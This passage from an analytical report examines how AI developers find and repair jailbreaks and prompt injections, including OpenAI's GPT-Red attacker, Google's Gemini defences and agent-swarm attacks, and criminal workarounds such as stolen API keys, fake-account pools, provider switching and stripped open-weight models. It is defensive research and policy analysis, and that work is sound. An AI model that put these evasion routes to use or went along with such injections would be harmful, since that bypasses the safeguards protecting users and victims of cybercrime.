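The last row is the best guide to how GPT-5.6 would handle unfamiliar attacks. On the worst of those tests, close to half the attacks succeeded. OpenAI deliberately made these tests hard. For example, it trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the recorded failures come from grading errors and ambiguous tasks.

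The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. The test also left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, which would stop some attacks.

The test also favored GPT-5.6 because OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could still revise its attacks during the test. In the trial runs, later versions of an attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking any given defender, so a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often than GPT-Red did.

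### What retraining costs, and how often it happens

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this run the largest safety training run ever documented, and few other developers could afford one like it.

Using the finished attacker is probably far cheaper. OpenAI was going to train GPT-5.6 with reinforcement learning anyway, so it could add attacks to tasks the model would already have practised. The company makes most of its attack exercises by letting the attacker edit one input in an existing task. A program can check many of the outcomes, such as whether the model revealed a secret number, so staff don't have to label each one. It is harder to tell whether a jailbroken answer about chemistry is harmful, and GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on injections.

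OpenAI says it used early versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3. Wallace and colleagues write in their paper that this began with GPT-5.2. Either starting point gives four or five numbered releases in about six months, or one every five to seven weeks.

A new release every six weeks is fast for retraining a main model, but slow for stopping an attack already in use. Suppose OpenAI keeps to that schedule and an attacker finds a new prompt injection ten days after each release. If only retraining can stop it, the injection works for 32 out of every 42 days, or 76% of the time. Developers also need faster repairs between releases. OpenAI sent out the retrained Atlas browser agent as a security update, which could shorten the wait if it can do this often.

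Before release, OpenAI tests each model on attacks it kept out of training. It also checks general abilities and whether the model refuses legitimate requests, because a model could resist every injection by doing very little. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 lost none of its normal capabilities. On the hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

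### Google's loop for Gemini

Google builds its Gemini model into Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail and Docs, so Gemini regularly reads documents and emails from strangers. To update its defences, Google collects new attacks from its own red-teamers, automated search, a bug bounty and public reports, according to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). Staff reproduce each one, check that it isn't a duplicate and assign somebody to deal with it.

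A tool called Simula then generates variants, much like the proliferation Anthropic uses for its jailbreak classifiers. Google keeps some for testing and uses the rest to retrain its detectors. It also rewrites the instructions for defences that rely on a language model, and trains Gemini itself to ignore commands hidden in the material it reads.

For urgent cases, Google changes simple rules instead. A rule can make the agent ask the user before acting, remove suspicious parts of web links, or restrict which tools the agent may use one after another. Staff can change these rules through a central configuration, which is faster than retraining. The rules can also limit the damage from an injection nobody has seen before, because they apply to the agent's actions regardless of how the injection is worded.

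Google tests an update by running simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence. Gavish says that training Gemini in this way has made attacks succeed less often without making the model less efficient at routine work, but gives no success rates or repair times.

### Fixed and adapted attacks on four Gemini models

Google DeepMind published its own figures in November 2026, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins by describing how quickly tests have become outdated. By mid-2025, the fixed attacks in older benchmarks no longer worked on leading models. That autumn, researchers broke models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 by using attackers that adapted to their targets. By autumn 2026, attacks that people had written for the public contest succeeded less than 1% of the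 time against recent Gemini models.

Google had almost solved the problem, judging by those fixed attacks. Kurakin and colleagues then had a team of AI agents search for new attacks on each model. They built 100 simulated tasks in which an agent does something for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, while the attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool, such as one that records health data. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions for the attacker to aim for, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising that an action was dangerous.

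For each task, 16 attacking agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and looked at one another's best attempts. Each agent could test 20 injections on the defender, for a maximum of 320 per task. An attack counted as successful only if the defender used the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details.

| Defender | Tasks resisted for 150 tries, attacker Gemini 3.6 Flash | Same, attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same, attacker Gemini 4 Argon | Tasks resisted for all 320 tries, attacker Gemini 4 Argon |
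|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust model, but the strongest attacker still succeeded on 34% of the tasks. Its successes rose from 13 tasks after 150 tries to 34 after 320, with no sign of levelling off, so more tries would probably have produced more successes. Against each of three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, attacks succeeded on 99% of tasks at the full budget.

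These figures describe the models without their usual protection, because Google switched off the defences outside the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists safeguards that act while the model is running, as well as monitoring and account enforcement after launch. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside defences on, using scenarios from an older benchmark. The attacking model, GLM-5.3, broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted attacks much better here than in the main experiment, but the attacker had fewer tries and different goals, so the outside defences may explain only part of the difference.

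Google's and OpenAI's percentages are not comparable because Google counted a task as lost if any try succeeded, while OpenAI averaged over attempts, and the two companies used different scenarios and attackers. Within each company's results, though, the model did better against old human attacks than against attacks written specifically for it. If the companies had reported only the tests with old human attacks, the published failure rate would have been roughly zero for both GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon.

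### Who gains more from automation

Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can see the reasoning that a product hides from its users, spend more on computing than almost any attacker, and attack a model before anyone else has access to it. Retraining a model can also stop attacks that outsiders have already prepared from working. When OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others.

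Kurakin and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the defender's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and defender, seeing the reasoning raised the share of tasks broken from 27% to 39%. With the same attacker against Gemini 4 Argon, the share rose from zero to 8%. Using a better attacking model made a bigger difference. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without seeing its reasoning, the share broken rose from 27% to 66%.

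That is a disadvantage for defenders, because outsiders can use strong models too. Outsiders also choose their attacks after the developer has settled on a defence, which is how Nasr and colleagues defeated most of 12 published defences in October 2025. Attackers can practise in private, so the operator of a real system might see nothing unusual until an attack works. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of a vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real one, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

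Attackers can also learn from their successes. In most of the Google experiments, the attacking agents started with a fixed list of strategies. When Kurakin and colleagues let Gemini 4 Argon add each successful strategy to the list, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks on only 5% of tasks, down from 34%. They did not report the same test with Gemini 4 Argon defending, so its 87% resistance rate may overstate its robustness.

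The best evidence on whether attack or defence is improving faster comes from tests in which each Gemini model attacks itself. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted attacks in 17% of tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 82%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 73% and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. Defence improved faster than attack over these four models as a whole, although Argon comes from a different line of models than the three Flash versions. With 100 tasks, the dip between 3.7 and 3.8 could be chance.

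Only developers that keep updating their models get that gain. The same Gemini 3.8 Flash model resisted attacks on 73% of tasks when the attacker was a model of its own generation, but on 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. A company that keeps running its agents on an old model becomes easier to attack each time a stronger model comes out.

For now, most outsiders probably have weaker attacker models than Google does. Someone who used Gemini 4 Argon through Google's public service would face the safety classifiers that the researchers switched off. Open-weight models lack these controls, but the three that Kurakin and colleagues tried as attackers broke at most about 3% of Gemini 4 Argon's tasks within 150 tries. Estimates cited by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that open models trail the leading ones by four to eight months. If so, Google has roughly that long to train a successor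 before anyone can download an attacker as good as Argon.

Independent tests have produced less favourable results than the developers' own. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026) reports tests using attacks optimised against GPT-5.1. These attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time on GPT-5.2, 35.9% on GPT-5.4 and 60% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although OpenAI had trained at least GPT-5.4 with a forerunner of GPT-Red. Some of the attacks hid text in the descriptions of an agent's tools, and the attacker in OpenAI's training could not change those descriptions. That may explain part of the gap between these results and OpenAI's, and it suggests that a model can become robust to the attacks its developer trains it on while remaining vulnerable to others.

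Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on training the model. The defenses around the model also have flaws. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a restricted setting meant to be safer, and accessed a user's entire chat history. OpenAI patched the flaw.

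## Criminal users, resold access and models that cannot be updated

Researchers, hobbyists and official testers found most of the jailbreaks described so far, and they usually set out to break one particular model. A criminal who wants a phishing page or a way into a company's network can use any model that helps. When a developer improves a safeguard, the criminal can look for a new jailbreak, open a new account, buy someone else's access, try another company's model or download a model that nobody supervises. The developer's fix covers only some of these routes.

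Evidence about real attackers is incomplete. Developers see only what happens on their own services, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the most capable attackers may avoid those services for that reason. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. In many incidents, AI assistance leaves no visible trace, according to the security company Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026).

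### A jailbreak becomes a product

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells network security. On March 13, 2026, Trim posted a free guide to a criminal forum explaining how to get Claude Opus to write malware, saying he wanted to earn a reputation. On June 21 he returned with a product that scans websites for weaknesses. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue the most serious findings and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, to write reports on how to exploit them. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for business partners.

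Cato published its account on July 21, 130 days after the guide appeared and 30 days after the product did. Maor describes no ban, takedown or arrest, so Trim had no known need to return under another name.

Anthropic had 100 days between the guide and the product to find the guide and train a classifier on it. If it did, the fix did not deter Trim from building on Opus. Trim's claims about how well his methods work are partly advertising, though another forum user confirmed them.

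Maor is most worried that the product used instructions adapted from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. He calls that prompt the main mechanism that stops Fable 5 from helping criminals, which overstates its importance because the model also relies on classifiers and training. A prompt written for Fable 5 also doesn't give Opus 4.8, a weaker model, Fable 5's abilities.

Trim's guide reveals more about what criminals do when a safeguard works. Trim told readers where to buy a Claude API key for $4. An API key is a code that lets a program send requests to a model, with the charges going to a customer's account. For requests that Claude still refused, Trim listed models from other companies. His last resort was a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed, running on a server rented for about $3 an hour.

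### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft took legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says members collected login details that customers had accidentally exposed online and used them to access accounts on AI services. The members then altered what the services could do and resold access to people who made sexual images, including images of celebrities without their consent.

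In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people, and the court allowed it to seize a website that their network depended on. Masada explained the following month, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, that the lawsuit targeted people who built tools to get around safeguards. On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police.

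Microsoft considers the seizure an effective disruption. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and one message claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users. If so, the seizure may have cut off far more people than an ordinary account ban would. Microsoft did not say how long the network had operated before it was discovered or whether its members started again elsewhere. Naming people probably makes it harder for them to return, but other groups can still collect exposed login details in the same way.

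### Weeks on stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers the newer cases, which come from operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They stole API keys from several victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group and added measures to detect members who came back, but did not say whether any had.

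In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, which hid the activity among the legitimate owners' requests. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14 of them. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign but does not report the hacktivist returning.

Anthropic did see one banned user return. It accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fake accounts to copy Claude's reasoning and train its Qwen models on it. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts.

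Alibaba was not seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, but access on that scale could also help someone find a jailbreak. AISI's automated search for a universal jailbreak took more than 600,000 requests. Spread over 3,500 accounts, that is about 170 requests each, and at Alibaba's peak rate the search would take around five hours. Classifiers would block many of those requests, so the accounts would attract more attention than Alibaba's did, but a developer that examines each account separately could still miss the search.

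### The options of a blocked user

Sometimes a blocked user makes a more modest request that needs no jailbreak. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce propaganda in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

People who want a jailbreak can also buy one. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that around the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a user of a criminal forum asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on them, and said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale on Telegram. This shows demand for jailbreaks, but the prompts on sale may no longer work.

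The market in resold access is better documented. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports that the identity company Okta found sellers offering AI models at discounts of 70% to 90%. Much of the supply comes from malware that copies saved logins from people's browsers. Okta examined one set of data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and found thousands of login tokens that still worked, though many were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts. Other sellers open fake accounts to collect free trial credit. One such service, "Poison Claude", had nearly 900 active users.

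Google found a service called Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports Google's findings that some victims of this kind of theft received fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and that some lost $1 million before the access was cut off.

Criminals also use stolen access for attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an automated hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. Thieves also move quickly to find new keys. According to Sophos, attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to AI providers, within 36 hours and targeted databases containing provider keys.

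Many buyers are probably not planning a crime beyond the purchase. Some want a cheap programming assistant, and others live where the developer does not offer its service. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally supplies American models to China. Sellers can also cheat their buyers. Anthropic found a group selling discounted "Claude" access that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

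A stolen key normally comes with the same classifiers as a legitimately purchased one, so a fix for a jailbreak protects the service against both. Someone who buys a stolen key can get around bans at the owner's expense. How long this lasts depends largely on how soon the owner notices. The owner is likely to notice a sudden bill for $100,000, but an attacker who uses a busy company's key sparingly might go undetected for weeks, long after the developer could have retrained a classifier.

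| Option | Reported price or scale | Does the original developer's fix still apply? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jailbreak | Cheap prompts, of unknown quality | Only if it covers the new jailbreak | Fixes that block variants |
| New account | Pools of thousands of fake accounts | Yes | Checks that link accounts to one another |
| Stolen or resold access | $4 for a key, about $60 a month for an unlimited plan | Yes | The owner noticing and cancelling the key |
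| Another provider | The price of an ordinary account | No | The other provider's safeguards |
| Open-weight model | Free to download, about $3 an hour for a server in Trim's example | No | Less capable models and the cost of hardware |

FAR.AI's cost estimates for Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 suggest that changing provider can be much cheaper than defeating a better safeguard. A criminal who needs only moderately good help has little reason to spend the extra money. Companies can make switching harder by warning one another about users they ban, as Anthropic did in several of its cases.

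Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit copying. The criminals it caught were using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which is consistent with Fable 5's stricter classifiers driving them away. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### What the UK agency found in November 2026

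On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using frameworks, originally built for red teams, that let AI agents carry out an intrusion step by step. The attackers ran them on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which made attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive.

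Resold access and open models are two of the ways attackers can keep using AI after an account ban. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each. This matters because a better classifier can still stop someone who uses resold access to Claude or GPT, but has no effect on someone running an open model.

The NCSC said that the weaknesses these attacks exploited were not new and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks also generate a lot of conspicuous activity on a victim's network, so they are easy to detect for now. Against such attacks, installing updates and protecting passwords would probably help potential victims more than a faster jailbreak fix at any single AI company.

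### Models that nobody can update

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can release a safer version later, but people can keep using the old one. They can also leave out any separate classifier and retrain the model so that it stops refusing. A company that hosts the model for customers can add safeguards to its own service, but not to anyone else's copy.

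For a downloaded copy of a model, the repair time W in the exposure formula is infinite. Once one serious jailbreak works on the copy, it works for as long as somebody keeps that copy, so the exposed share of time approaches 100%.

The safeguards may not do much in the first place. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

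Developers therefore have to do their safety work before they publish the weights. They can test what the model could do for an attacker who removes its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and withhold the weights if the model is too dangerous. They can also offer the model through their own service first. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The government testers released their assessment on July 23, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Eleven days is enough time for a preliminary test but very little time to retrain a model that fails it.

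### Removing hazardous training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous skills. According to Antipov, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026. The company wanted the model to keep its general programming ability.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

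| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Someone who switched from Kimi K3 to the filtered model still got a much better hacking tool.

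Moonshot's narrower goal was to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what open models can do in cyberattacks. It met that goal on this test. DeepSeek's model scored higher, so an attacker choosing only by hacking ability would gain nothing from switching to K3.1 Pro. But if every developer follows the same rule, the least cautious one sets the limit for all of them.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering under more controlled conditions by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject but as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted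 this far better than models protected by other methods. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model trained without text about a particular virus lacks facts that it cannot easily work out. Finding a software flaw depends much more on skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. Moonshot could test how lasting its cuts are by retraining the released model on hacking material and measuring how quickly the missing 9.5 points come back.

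### How far behind the open models are

The government tests show that Kimi K3 was substantially behind the best models at hacking in July 2026. One test asked models to write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

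Average scores can understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. No defenders were watching the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone gave it a way in.

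Open models are also improving quickly. GLM-5.2, the best open model for cyberattacks in June, reached only step 11 of the same simulation. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long tasks than the open models the company had tested before. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored above zero on one of the benchmarks Irregular uses.

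How much a closed model's fixes can achieve depends on its lead over open models. Suppose an attacker uses a closed model whenever a jailbreak for it works and Kimi K3 the rest of the time. If a working jailbreak is available 50% of the time, the attacker averages about 22.8 steps of the simulation. Faster repair that cuts this to 10% lowers the average by 4.6 steps, to about 18.2. Once an open model can reach step 26, the same improvement in repair lowers the average by only one step. Harm does not rise evenly with the number of steps, but fast fixes still become less useful as open models catch up, until a stronger closed model widens the gap again.

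### Does the delay help?

Events in 2026 partly support the view that the delay gives defenders time to prepare. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, while *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

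Fixing a software flaw before attackers have a model that can find it brings a lasting benefit, provided that users install the fix. The marked rise that the NCSC announced three weeks later suggests that the quiet period was short. Defenders may have had only a few months, and it is hard to say how much of that time was due to safeguards on closed models. Preparing defences against a biological attack takes much longer than patching software, so the four-to-eight-month delay that AISI cites would help defenders less in that case.

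The opposing view is that attackers merely switch models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, giving criminals more choices outside monitored services. Trim had alternatives ready before he had a product. If the attacks the NCSC sees need only familiar techniques, an open model half a year behind may be good enough for attackers.

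Criminals' behaviour suggests that open models are not yet a full substitute for closed models. They steal, resell and pay for access to Claude even though they could download an open model for free. Some of this is convenience, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. But one Russian-speaking group that Anthropic tracked evidently thought a stronger model was worth the trouble. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model.

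Both views can be right about different attackers. Faster fixes do little to stop someone who sends phishing emails or looks for unpatched servers, since several open models can already help with those tasks. Fast fixes matter more for attacks that only the strongest models make possible, but only until an open model catches up.

Closed developers can influence how soon that happens. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of passing its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts and using some of the answers to train its own models. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could become more capable in dangerous areas even when those answers contained little about them, and the stronger model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but if it is right, banning fake accounts slows the arrival of open models that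 cannot be fixed after release, as well as interrupting individual users.

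## Deployment practices that reduce exposure without retraining the model

Without changing the weights, a developer that hosts its own model can make jailbreaks take longer to find, detect working ones sooner, fix them faster, or limit the damage until a fix is ready. Developers have published few measurements of these practices, so most of the evidence in the table is indirect.

| Practice | What it changes | Evidence | Cost to users |
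|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts after repeated blocks | Lengthens the search for a jailbreak | AISI's automated search took more than 600,000 requests | Wrongful suspensions |
| Monitoring across an account's requests | Lengthens the search and speeds detection | OpenAI's enforcement process flagged every active red-teamer in a two-day test | Stored conversations |
| Identity checks | Make it harder to return after a ban | Little direct measurement | Less privacy, and some honest users cannot pass |
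| Staged release | Delays the first public jailbreak | Leading developers do it but publish no comparisons | Later access or more refusals |
| Review after the fact | Speeds detection | Mixed, since Anthropic gave it a lower priority | Stored conversations |
| Paid reporting | Speeds detection | Bounty hunters have found serious jailbreaks in Anthropic's system | None directly |
| Watching public forums | Speeds detection | Misses jailbreaks that people share privately | None |
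| Classifiers that follow a written policy | Speed repair | OpenAI reports faster changes but gives no times | Slower answers or higher costs |
| Temporary blocks | Speed repair | Cisco and Google both use simple rules for urgent cases | More blocked harmless requests |
| Suspending one capability | Limits harm during repair | Anthropic sends risky requests for Fable 5 to a weaker model | Loss of that capability |

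### Making attackers search for longer

Attackers need to keep trying after each refusal, and a developer can prevent this by suspending accounts whose requests its classifiers keep blocking. If the classifiers had blocked half of the 600,000 requests in AISI's search, and the service had suspended each account after 50 blocks, the attacker would have needed 6,000 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba had nearly 5,000, so this limit might not stop a large company, but it would stop most individuals.

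A stricter limit also suspends more honest users. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. At a 5% rate, a programmer who starts ten sessions a day would trigger them about every other day, and a limit of ten blocks would suspend the account after about 20 days of work. The developer can avoid some of these suspensions by counting only requests for clearly prohibited help, such as ransomware. The developer also has to add up the blocks across linked accounts.

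A ban achieves little if the banned person can return within minutes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how long a ban delays an attacker. One red team attacks the safeguards, and the developer tells its members when it would have banned them but lets them continue. A second team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. For each ban, the developer adds that time to the first team's total attack time. Some methods, probably including some of the cheapest, are illegal to test, so experts have to estimate their effect. OpenAI showed that it would have banned its red-teamers but did not show how soon they could have returned.

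The hypothetical developer in that paper checks identities through a service such as login.gov, which the US government runs. Such checks would make it much harder to open thousands of accounts but would do less against stolen keys. Asking for fresh proof of identity when a user requests a risky capability, such as penetration testing, would help against stolen keys and spare everyone else from handing over documents.

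A staged release limits who can search for jailbreaks in a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners, while the public got the more heavily guarded Fable 5. OpenAI instead often launches a model with stricter rules and more computing power for checking answers, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the risks, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The first jailbreaks then have to get past more safeguards, though early users also get more refusals.

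### Noticing a jailbreak sooner

Checks that run before the user sees an answer have to be quick, so they miss things that a slower model might catch. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks after showing the answer, so that users don't have to wait.

How much such a review catches depends heavily on which conversations it covers. Suppose an attacker needs 40 conversations and the developer reviews a random 1% of all traffic. The developer then has only a 33% chance of reviewing at least one of the 40. If a lightweight classifier first picks out the conversations about biology, the developer may be able to review all of them. It still needs a reviewer that recognises the harmful ones and staff who can act on the results, which is where Anthropic's review fell short.

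Bounties bring in jailbreaks from people who prefer to be paid legally. In Clymer and colleagues' proposal, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The developer would learn about some of the jailbreaks available to criminals and could then block them for every other buyer. But the purchases would also give criminals money and a reason to look for more jailbreaks.

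Watching public forums is cheap and doesn't inconvenience users. It works best against jailbreaks that spread widely, which also most urgently need a fix. It can't replace a bounty or monitoring of the service itself, because it misses the ones that people keep private, such as the family of jailbreaks that stayed on Discord for months.

### Classifiers that follow a written policy

A conventional safeguard classifier learns from examples that people labeled according to a set of rules, not from the rules themselves. If the rules change, the developer needs new examples and has to train the classifier again.

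In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a written policy, which the developer supplies along with the text. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. The developer can change what the model blocks by editing the policy, without any training, so a new rule can take effect as soon as the developer has tested it.

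OpenAI built these models on the approach behind its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, but doesn't say how much faster. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI limits this use by running the tool only on text that a faster classifier has flagged, as in the two-stage monitoring of ChatGPT agent.

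The flexibility also reduces accuracy somewhat. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports results from a test in which a model got credit for a text only if it judged the text correctly under every one of several policies. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. An edited policy could therefore serve the same purpose as Cisco's narrow rules until a retrained classifier is ready.

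Editing the policy changes what a guard model blocks only if the model follows the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking texts that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and checking whether the guard now allowed them. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, allowed them 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built specifically to follow policies, allowed them only 36% of the time.

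This is a serious problem for a developer trying to relax a rule that blocks too many harmless requests. It is less clear whether it affects jailbreak fixes, which usually add a rule, because a guard may be better at applying a new rule than at ignoring an old one. The developer can check by running the guard on examples of the jailbreak with and without the new rule. If the verdicts barely change, the rule has not fixed the jailbreak.

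Newer guards try to improve on this. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge the actions of AI agents, using examples in which either the policy or the agent's behaviour had changed. This should teach a guard that the same action can be acceptable under one policy and not under another. Their 4-billion-parameter model judged 89.3% of cases correctly on one benchmark but only 71.8% on another.

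*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a faster system, which organises policies in a tree. The model first chooses the branch that applies to a request, then judges the request under that branch's policies. Together, the two steps take 240 milliseconds on average, quick enough to run before an answer appears. The system classified 93.7% of test cases correctly and chose the right place in the tree 93.1% of the time. If a developer fixes a problem by adding a rule to one branch, the rule could miss some relevant requests because the model sends them to the wrong branch.

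A policy-following guard is still a language model, so attackers can try to fool it too. A rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent won't help if the guard fails to detect that a disguised request is about one. The developer can describe the disguise in the policy, but has to do this again for each new disguise.

### Temporary blocks and suspended features

Developers can prepare some repairs before anyone finds a jailbreak. They can build switches that lower a classifier's threshold, send requests on one subject to a weaker model, or make an agent ask permission before it acts. They can also decide in advance who may use each switch and test how many harmless requests it would block. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before launch. A tested switch could let a developer meet even a deadline as short as the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly got in June 2026.

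Temporary blocks do more damage to the service if nobody removes them. Suppose each one affects 0.1% of harmless requests and the developer adds one every ten days. If the blocks don't overlap, they will affect 3.6% of harmless requests after a year. If the developer removes each block after five days, when a tested fix replaces it, the figure never rises above 0.1%, apart from any false positives the fix adds.

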